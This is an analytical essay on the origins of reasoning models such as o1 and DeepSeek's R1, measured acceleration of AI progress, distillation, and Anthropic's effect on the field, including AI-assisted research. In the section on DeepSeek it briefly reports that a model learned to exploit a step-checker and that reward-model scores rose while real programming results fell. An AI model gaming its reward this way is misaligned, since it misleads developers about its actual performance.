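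This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. DeepSeek's base model began with an average score of 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a problem has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, but with a 1% chance per attempt, that falls to 15%. The team's first experiments, on much smaller models, had brought no meaningful improvement on the same test.

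After 10,400 training steps the model scored 77.9%. Its answers had also grown much longer, although the researchers never rewarded length. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" had become five to seven times as common. The answers from this version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages, adding readable examples and rewards for answers that people would prefer.

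Longer answers help because a transformer does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more calculation in total. It can also build on intermediate results or go back when a step looks wrong. Many short attempts are a poor substitute because none can use what the others found. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 9.3% on the AIME with one attempt per problem and only 13.4% when Guo and colleagues took the most common of 64 answers. R1 scored 79.8% with one attempt. On a wider set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote about 8,800 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's answers averaged 711 tokens.

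### Where the ideas came from

Google researchers led by Jason Wei published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* in January 2022. They put eight worked examples, with every step written out, before each question. This raised the score of Google's largest model on school maths problems from 18% to 57%. That May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google found that just adding "Let's think step by step" also helped a great deal. Willison describes o1 as a specialised extension of that trick in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

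The step from prompting to training came in March 2022 with STaR, by Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google. Their model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and they kept only the reasoning that led to a correct answer. When the model failed, they gave it the answer and asked it to explain why that was right. They then trained the model on these explanations and repeated the process. R1's training also reinforces reasoning that leads to correct answers, but it makes failed attempts less likely as well.

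OpenAI and DeepMind did much of the work on checking each step of a model's reasoning. In 2022, DeepMind researchers compared rewarding correct steps with rewarding correct final answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of single steps and trained a second model to predict them. When that model chose the best of many solutions to each problem, the system solved 78% of a set of competition problems.

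DeepSeek tried checking the model's reasoning step by step, but gave it up. Guo and colleagues found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was right, and the model learned to exploit the checker. They also tried a tree search like AlphaGo's, but text has far more possible continuations than Go, and they couldn't train a good enough value network. They warned that these failures don't prove either method unworkable. But DeepSeek evidently didn't need the AGI labs' work on step-checking to build R1. It drew more on Google's work on prompting, STaR's rule of learning from correct answers, and a simplified version of a reinforcement-learning method that OpenAI published in 2017.

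Combining language models with reinforcement learning was an obvious goal well before o1. *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, an interview published by the investor Sequoia Capital, calls it a "holy grail" for many leading labs.

### How much faster progress became

The most careful study of the speed-up is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It uses four measures of capability:

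- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI);
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time;
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics tests;
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

The researchers fitted eight types of curve to each measure. One was a single straight line, which would mean steady progress. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third allowed a straight line to bend, and the other five were curves that steepen over time. Because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data, the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. They fitted it to early data, checked its forecast for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated this.

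On the first three measures, the two separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their line rose two to three times as fast as the other. Some of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the study is better evidence that progress sped up than of how much it sped up.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that labs haven't focused their training on such conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

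Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for other models. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

Epoch AI's earlier date for the change seems to count against o1 as the cause, but it is probably a product of the method. The analysis put the change in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with a 90% interval that ended in August. It required the lines before and after the change to meet, which makes a sudden jump look earlier than it was. This effect can be large. The newer lines, extended backwards, cross around February 2024, although the models on the upper line began to appear only in September. The same earlier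 analysis put the acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024, a month after o1-preview.

### Why mathematics and programming gained most

Reinforcement learning needs a reward that the model can't easily exploit. A program can compare a number with the right answer, or run code against tests, thousands of times an hour, but it can't grade an essay nearly as well. DeepSeek even left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because their correctness was too hard to check.

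For general requests, DeepSeek used a reward model, as in RLHF. In one experiment, the model's scores kept rising while results on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used those scores in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. OpenAI's gains were also uneven, as human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

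The three measures that accelerated cover mostly mathematics and programming, so they may overstate how much AI progress as a whole has sped up. Faster progress in programming alone would still matter a great deal, because AI research consists largely of writing and running code.

### Do AGI labs deserve the credit?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set every record on both of Epoch AI's ECI lines, all ten for non-reasoning models and all thirteen for reasoning models. They led the field both before and after progress sped up, so their leadership alone can't explain the acceleration. The method changed, and so did the amount of money and chips they put into it.

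OpenAI's share of the records rose the most, from four of the ten earlier ones to ten of the thirteen later ones. This is partly because it releases models often. Several of its ten later records improved only slightly on OpenAI's own previous record.

OpenAI's contribution depends on how soon another lab would have trained a reasoning model. If another lab had started the same steeper trend eight months after OpenAI did, the frontier would have reached every later level eight months late. OpenAI deserves credit for the whole difference between the two lines only if nobody else would ever have trained a reasoning model. In that case, if the old trend had continued, the frontier would have reached its June 2026 level nearly three years later, in 2029.

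### What OpenAI disclosed and what DeepSeek published

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that the company had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning to improve its chain of thought. Two graphs showed o1's AIME accuracy rising steadily with more training and with more time to think. The announcement didn't describe the algorithm, the training problems or the rewards. OpenAI also hid the model's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary instead, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

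Even so, rivals learned that the approach worked, that it kept improving with more compute, and that it didn't require a much larger base model. Some had probably been looking for the approach already, because Reuters had reported in November 2023 that OpenAI staff were excited about a system called Q* that could solve school maths problems.

DeepSeek published far more in January 2025, including the algorithm, the rewards, the failed attempts and the model, which anyone could download. Guo and colleagues later reported that R1's additional training took 147,000 GPU-hours, or about $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining the base model had taken 2.66 million GPU-hours, about 18 times as many. These figures exclude salaries and earlier experiments, but they show that a company with a good base model could afford to turn it into a reasoning model.

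R1 roughly matched the December version of o1 in mathematics and competitive programming. It scored lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and much lower on questions about obscure facts (30.1% against 47.0%).

### Did others find it independently?

Several developers released reasoning models within a few months of o1-preview. The AIME scores below are for a single attempt per problem.

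| Model | Developer | Released | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | November 2024 | 50.0% |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 79.2% |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 79.8% |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, second version | Google DeepMind | 21 January 2025 | 73.3% |

Moonshot AI, another Chinese start-up, launched Kimi k1.5 little more than an hour after R1, according to Zheng (2025) in *Chinese AI Firms Debut New LLMs to Rival OpenAI's Powerful O1*. Its paper came out a few hours after DeepSeek's, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*. Moonshot can't have copied R1 in that time, and it had been releasing reasoning models since November, starting with one for mathematics (Pandaily, *Follow-Up On OpenAI, China’s o1-Class Reasoning Models Are Being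 Introduced*). *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that, like DeepSeek's, uses neither tree search nor a model to check each step.

DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 in November too, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, and Google had released the first version of its model in December. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), five days after R1's release, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported that long reasoning and self-correction could appear in a much smaller model trained on only 8,000 maths problems. The researchers had very probably started this work before they saw DeepSeek's paper.

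These groups seem to have worked largely independently of each other, but all of them published after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The best evidence that somebody would have developed reasoning models without OpenAI is therefore their earlier work. In February 2024, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1, in a paper on training models to do mathematics. In July, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which had learned by reinforcement to write proofs that a computer can check. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

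The base models had also become good enough only recently. DeepSeek's first attempts, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, failed, but it succeeded with models of 32 billion or more. This fits Ogburn and Thomas's view that inventions come once their ingredients are available. By the end of 2024, several companies had strong base models, the published ideas and enough money for the extra training.

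On the other hand, a team that didn't know about o1 might have given up after those first failures, or spent another year on tree search. So OpenAI probably saved at least the four months between o1-preview and R1. Six months to a year is a reasonable guess, because so many groups were working on the problem and the training was cheap.

DeepSeek may have sped up the field as well. It gave other developers a working method for training reasoning models and put pressure on OpenAI, the leader. A week after R1's release, Sam Altman called the model impressive and wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

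### Distillation and the open-weight lag

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, which they had prepared mostly with R1. One of these models, built on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 72.6% on the AIME. When they instead put the same Qwen model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 47.0%. A lab trying to catch up may therefore get better results for less money by copying a strong model's reasoning than by repeating the original training.

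OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. They say they did not deliberately add such text in the last phase of pretraining.

R1 probably did not learn to reason mainly by copying o1. Its base model's training data ended in July 2024, before o1-preview came out, and OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning. DeepSeek also tested its method on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024. After reinforcement learning, that model scored 22.3% on the AIME, while Alibaba's own finished version scored 7.9%. So the method works on a model that had never seen o1's output. But 22.3% is far below R1's score, and output from older OpenAI models may still have improved R1's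 base model. Most of this evidence comes from DeepSeek, which has an interest in showing that R1 did not copy o1.

The dispute has since become diplomatic. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models, while DeepSeek's licence for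 R1 explicitly allows distillation.

Open-weight models have stayed close behind the leaders, though not as close as R1's launch suggested. By Epoch AI's central scores, R1 was three points below o1, and no open-weight model matched o1 until Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 in July 2025, seven months after o1. By the end of 2025, none had matched OpenAI's o3, released that April. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag may be longer for particular skills. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

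These lags probably understate how much time the leaders save the field, because followers can train on the leaders' outputs.

### DeepSeek's own aim

DeepSeek is an AGI lab by the definition used here. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who made his money running a hedge fund, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has described a similar ambition. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 therefore show that other labs pursuing AGI could have taken OpenAI's place, but they don't show that ordinary companies would soon have done so.

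Alibaba is a better test, because it is mainly a shopping and cloud-computing company and its chief executive named AGI as its primary goal only in February 2025. Three months earlier, its QwQ-32B-Preview had beaten o1-preview on the AIME, by 50.0% to 44.6%, but scored much lower on graduate-level science questions, with 54.5% against 73.3%. The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit that doesn't aim for AGI, also published a model in November 2024 that it had trained with rewards for checkable answers, though without the long reasoning of o1. Both organisations had o1 as an example. Their models show that organisations not founded to build AGI could do this kind of work, but not that they would have done it first.

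Without any AGI labs, reasoning models would probably have come more than a year later than they did. Chain-of-thought prompting works much better on large models, and reinforcement learning failed on DeepSeek's small ones. If large language models had arrived one to three years later without OpenAI, as seems likely from the history of GPT-3, reasoning models would have been delayed by much of that time too.

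## Anthropic: what one more competitor changed

When Anthropic started in 2021, OpenAI had already published GPT-3 and DeepMind had trained an even larger model. Somebody was going to build better models without Anthropic, so its effect depends on whether one more competitor made everyone go faster. Anthropic may have pushed rivals to release models sooner, and attracted money and people who would otherwise have stayed out of AI. Those effects probably sped up AI progress by weeks or a few months. More recently, Anthropic has used its own models to speed up its research. That could matter much more, but the best measurement of that speedup covers only Anthropic.

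### Leaving OpenAI

The group that left OpenAI around the end of 2020 had done much of the work behind its lead. Tom Brown and Ben Mann were listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the research on scaling laws. Dario Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that the group believed models would keep getting better, almost without end, as developers put in more compute, and that making them safe would take something besides scale. He has denied that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust.

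People worried about AI's dangers supplied much of Anthropic's early money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also backed DeepMind, led the first funding round of $124 million. In April 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, of $580 million. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed later that year.

### Holding back Claude

In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to "prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic said it built models like Claude because some safety problems, and some solutions to them, appear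 only in very capable systems.

Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in mid-2022 is the clearest case of an AGI lab deliberately slowing things down. Claude was a conversational assistant, so releasing it then might have started the boom several months before ChatGPT did. Amodei later told *Time* that he suspected holding back had been right, though he didn't think it clear-cut. But the decision could delay a boom only until OpenAI released a chatbot of its own. OpenAI hurried partly because some of its executives feared that a rival would release one first, and an unreleased Claude could cause that fear about as well as a released one.

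Anthropic's plans soon became hard to reconcile with its wish not to speed up AI progress. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that the company had pitched investors on spending $1 billion over 18 months to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. In the pitch, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone else to catch. When Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 the next year, some people who had talked to Anthropic's leaders complained that they had understood the company would not advance the frontier, though it had published no such promise.

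### From follower to leader

Claude 2, released in July 2023, scored almost seven points below GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. Claude 3 Opus took the lead by a fraction of a point in February 2024 and kept it for 40 days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led for twelve weeks that summer, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, and no public Claude model topped the index again until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

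If we delete every Claude model from this record, which runs to September 2026, the frontier hardly changes. It falls by at most 1.2 points in those three periods, or about ten weeks of progress at the pace of 2024. The record understates Anthropic's position in 2026 because it has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected organisations that April. A general index also doesn't fully reflect Anthropic's strength in programming. Still, any large effect Anthropic had on the public frontier before 2026 must have come through other companies.

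Anthropic's commercial success was less ambiguous. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. If Anthropic had only been taking customers from OpenAI, their combined growth would probably not have sped up like this. Without Anthropic, some of its customers would have paid OpenAI for a programming assistant, but perhaps later, because OpenAI would have had less reason to concentrate on one.

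### Would OpenAI have slowed down?

In 2023, two people on an online forum argued about Anthropic's effect. One thought a successful, careful lab could do a lot of good. The other thought any lab at the frontier makes the leading lab "feel the heat" and so build and release models faster and less carefully.

The critic pointed out that hardly anyone was close to OpenAI at the time. Google had not been a serious competitor in the months since ChatGPT, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed at the level of ChatGPT for longer and then sold GPT-4 without plugins or the ability to run code. But Anthropic had just announced a version of Claude that could take in 100,000 tokens at once, about three times as many as the largest version of GPT-4. The critic guessed that in nine months Anthropic had been responsible for two significant product features and had brought powerful AI forward by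 three to five months, mostly by prompting OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 early.

The defender expected so much competition that no single company would add much to it. They also doubted that a product arriving some months early would make powerful AI arrive equally early. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, the established labs would still have had enough money to carry on at nearly full speed, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. Regulators would also have started paying attention later, which would have offset some of the benefit of a delay.

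The critic replied that the total speedup is at least as large as the months saved on a product, because the effects of early money and talent compound and better AI helps develop the next generation. The defender didn't see why it would be larger. In the defender's view, releases that alarm rivals and excite investors were nearly certain to happen before powerful AI, so moving them all forward by three months should bring powerful AI forward by three months at most.

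The critic's figure looks too high. OpenAI had planned to hold its chatbot until GPT-4 was released, which happened fifteen weeks after ChatGPT came out, so fear of Anthropic can't have advanced the chatbot by much more than that. Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT's whole release was only eight to sixteen weeks, and Anthropic was at most one reason for its timing. GPT-4 doesn't look rushed, since OpenAI held it for about seven months after training. OpenAI also took six months to match Claude's 100,000-token context window.

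The formula for converting resources into time supports the same conclusion. Anthropic would have had to multiply the whole field's effective compute by a factor of 2.3 to 4 to bring AI forward by three to five months. In 2023 it spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure, a small fraction of what the largest technology companies were spending.

But the critic was right that OpenAI had few close rivals in 2023. No company except Anthropic matched GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index until May 2024. The defender also conceded that in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, they had been considerably more negative about the idea of a careful lab because they worried about exactly this kind of acceleration. By 2023 they thought one more competitor would add much less to it.

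### The same people at another company

If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, most of them would presumably have kept building large language models, with more chips than a start-up could offer at first. OpenAI might have moved faster with them, but it evidently had enough people without them, since it finished training GPT-4 less than two years after they left. The split turned one team that could build such a model into two.

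The second team added to the total effort only if its money and staff would not have gone to similar work anyway. Bankman-Fried and Tallinn might not have funded another frontier lab. Amazon, which invested $8 billion in 2023 and 2024, would surely have spent the money on AI, but it had trouble building strong models of its own. Its Nova Pro, released in December 2024, scored 123.9 on Epoch AI's index, below the March 2023 version of GPT-4. So Amazon's money very likely produced more progress at Anthropic than it would have at Amazon. Some researchers would also have been reluctant to work on frontier models at a company that seemed less concerned about safety, though nobody has counted them.

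At least by 2025, other companies could have supplied the competitive pressure that Anthropic did. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, which followed with GPT-5.2 after 23 days. Anthropic also competed closely with OpenAI, and the two companies released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, 5 February 2026. But a model released so soon after a rival's was already nearly finished. Competition over launch dates moves releases by days or weeks, and it moves the underlying research by less.

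Competitive pressure matters more when it changes how much a company spends or which research it drops. Anthropic could have had that effect in 2023 and 2024, before Google had fully caught up. A reasonable guess is that Anthropic's money and the pressure it put on competitors had together moved the field forward one to three months by the end of 2024.

### Did people worried about AI create the labs?

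Anthropic is the clearest example of a wider pattern in which people who feared advanced AI helped start the companies that built it. In February 2023 Altman posted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent, but his claim had some basis. Yudkowsky's institute ran the Singularity Summit, which DeepMind's founders used to approach Peter Thiel, their first big investor. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds research on AI's dangers, gave OpenAI $30 million, nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million OpenAI raised in donations.

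In a 2026 forum discussion, one participant explained how a small group of people concerned about safety could have had such a large effect. Most machine-learning researchers used to dismiss AGI, so although this group did only a small share of all capabilities research, it did a much larger share of the research by people who took AGI seriously, and it helped create the AGI labs. The participant thought this effect had since shrunk because the idea of AGI is now widespread, so persuading one more person to work on AI safety should add much less to capabilities than it did in 2021.

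Another participant disagreed about the present. In their view, many researchers now talk about AGI only because it has become respectable, and rarely work out for themselves what comes next. Those who do produce a roadmap that others follow, and often build what is on it themselves. This participant believed that most researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind still didn't take superintelligence or self-improving AI seriously, while people at Anthropic did, and that this had helped Anthropic catch up from far behind. They also argued that founding the labs should count as capabilities work, which would make the safety community responsible for a very significant fraction of the past decade's progress.

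The history of GPT-3 supports the claim about the early years, since OpenAI's rivals had the chips and the skills but not the conviction. The transformer is evidence against any claim that such people did most of the important work, because the researchers who published it were trying to improve translation. Fear of AGI is also hard to separate from belief in it. Sutskever and Legg believed in AGI strongly enough to devote their careers to it, and might have started labs even if nobody had warned them of the dangers.

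The idea of self-improving AI has now clearly spread beyond Anthropic. In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind that August, told the *Financial Times* that AI's contribution to its own development was driving the recent leap in Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Now that the head of a rival lab says this, one more believer in the idea probably makes little difference.

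### Twice as fast inside Anthropic

METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. (During that period, on 12 September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, ETV Bharat reported.) Its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for training compute and headcount, and staff surveys, and they conducted about 15 interviews. They wrote roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential before publication.

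Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times. They attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one.

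Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that share, but what remains is suggestive. The faster pace began around October 2025, about when Claude became able to program for hours without help. One researcher described finding very promising directions just by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. Early in 2026 Claude carried out almost none of the company's research work from start to finish, but by August it was doing about a quarter of it under human supervision. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

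To double overall progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). At the growth rates used earlier, better methods contribute 1.8 of a yearly total of 3.3, and larger training runs contribute the rest. If the total doubles to 6.6 while compute grows as before, methods must contribute 5.1, so they have to improve 2.8 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of two to three times.

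Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If progress is proportional to the square root of each, improving methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Easy improvements also run out sooner at the higher speed, so Cotra guessed that about ten times as much labour is now needed. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain in their productivity. The similarity of the two figures is weak evidence that either is right, because people judge their own productivity badly and Cotra considers the tenfold figure very uncertain.

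The philosopher Toby Ord made the strongest objection to the doubling, according to 80,000 Hours. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, the published test scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other parts of its analysis, and that Anthropic let it publish only the scores. That answers Ord, but it also means outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

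METR also said it might have underestimated the speed-up, because some growth rates had risen again very recently and test scores had sometimes lagged behind real-world effects. It said it might instead have overestimated the speed-up, because the tests favour tasks that a computer can check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

### Google DeepMind finds no significant speed-up

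In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon that October, Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant overall acceleration of its own AI research, according to a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The company had surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked its models on an index of 92 tests. AI was writing more than 75% of its production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human edits. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and diagnosed problems in training.

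The two companies' results are closer than they sound. Google DeepMind's index had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, which is the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The difference was not statistically significant, but a real speed-up of that size could easily go undetected in half a year of data. Argon itself scored above the trend, and the company credited more investment and compute.

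Six weeks later, Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement. Google had released more models in the meantime, so both statements may have been true when the company made them. Both also suited Google, because a safety report looks better if the risk is low, and the head of a lab trying to catch OpenAI and Anthropic has good reason to say that its progress is speeding up.

### One company's pace and the field's

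If Anthropic started slowly, part of its acceleration is catching up. Its speed-up looks smaller when measured against rivals' models than against its own past. METR thought this might mean that Anthropic had been catching up, or that it tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check.

| Date | Anthropic's best public model | OpenAI's best public model |
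|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 126.2 |
| 29 September 2025 | 146.9 | 150.0 |
| 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 161.7 |

Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year in the first period and 22 in the second, a 1.7-fold increase in pace. OpenAI's pace went from 15 points a year to 17. These rates depend on a handful of models, and Anthropic released a new one on each of the three dates, which makes its progress look slightly better than it was.

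The public frontier as a whole kept rising at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI had measured since September 2024. If the field had doubled its pace in October 2025, the best public model would have scored about 169 by the following June, but it scored 162.5. Labs may have sped up without it appearing in public scores yet, since Anthropic alone had three internal models better than anything it had released. But up to the summer of 2026, Anthropic's faster progress had mostly moved it from slightly behind OpenAI to level with OpenAI.

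Anthropic's effect on the field could become much larger. Hiring a researcher from OpenAI doesn't add to the number of researchers in the field, but using Claude to do research adds to the total amount of research. Anthropic keeps most of that benefit for itself, because it uses its strongest models internally and restricts the use of Claude to build competing systems. If its research really has doubled in speed, and its rivals' research has not, Anthropic will soon get well ahead of them, and the frontier will depend on it far more than it does now. If OpenAI and Google are getting the same help from their own models, the field would be accelerating almost as much without Anthropic.
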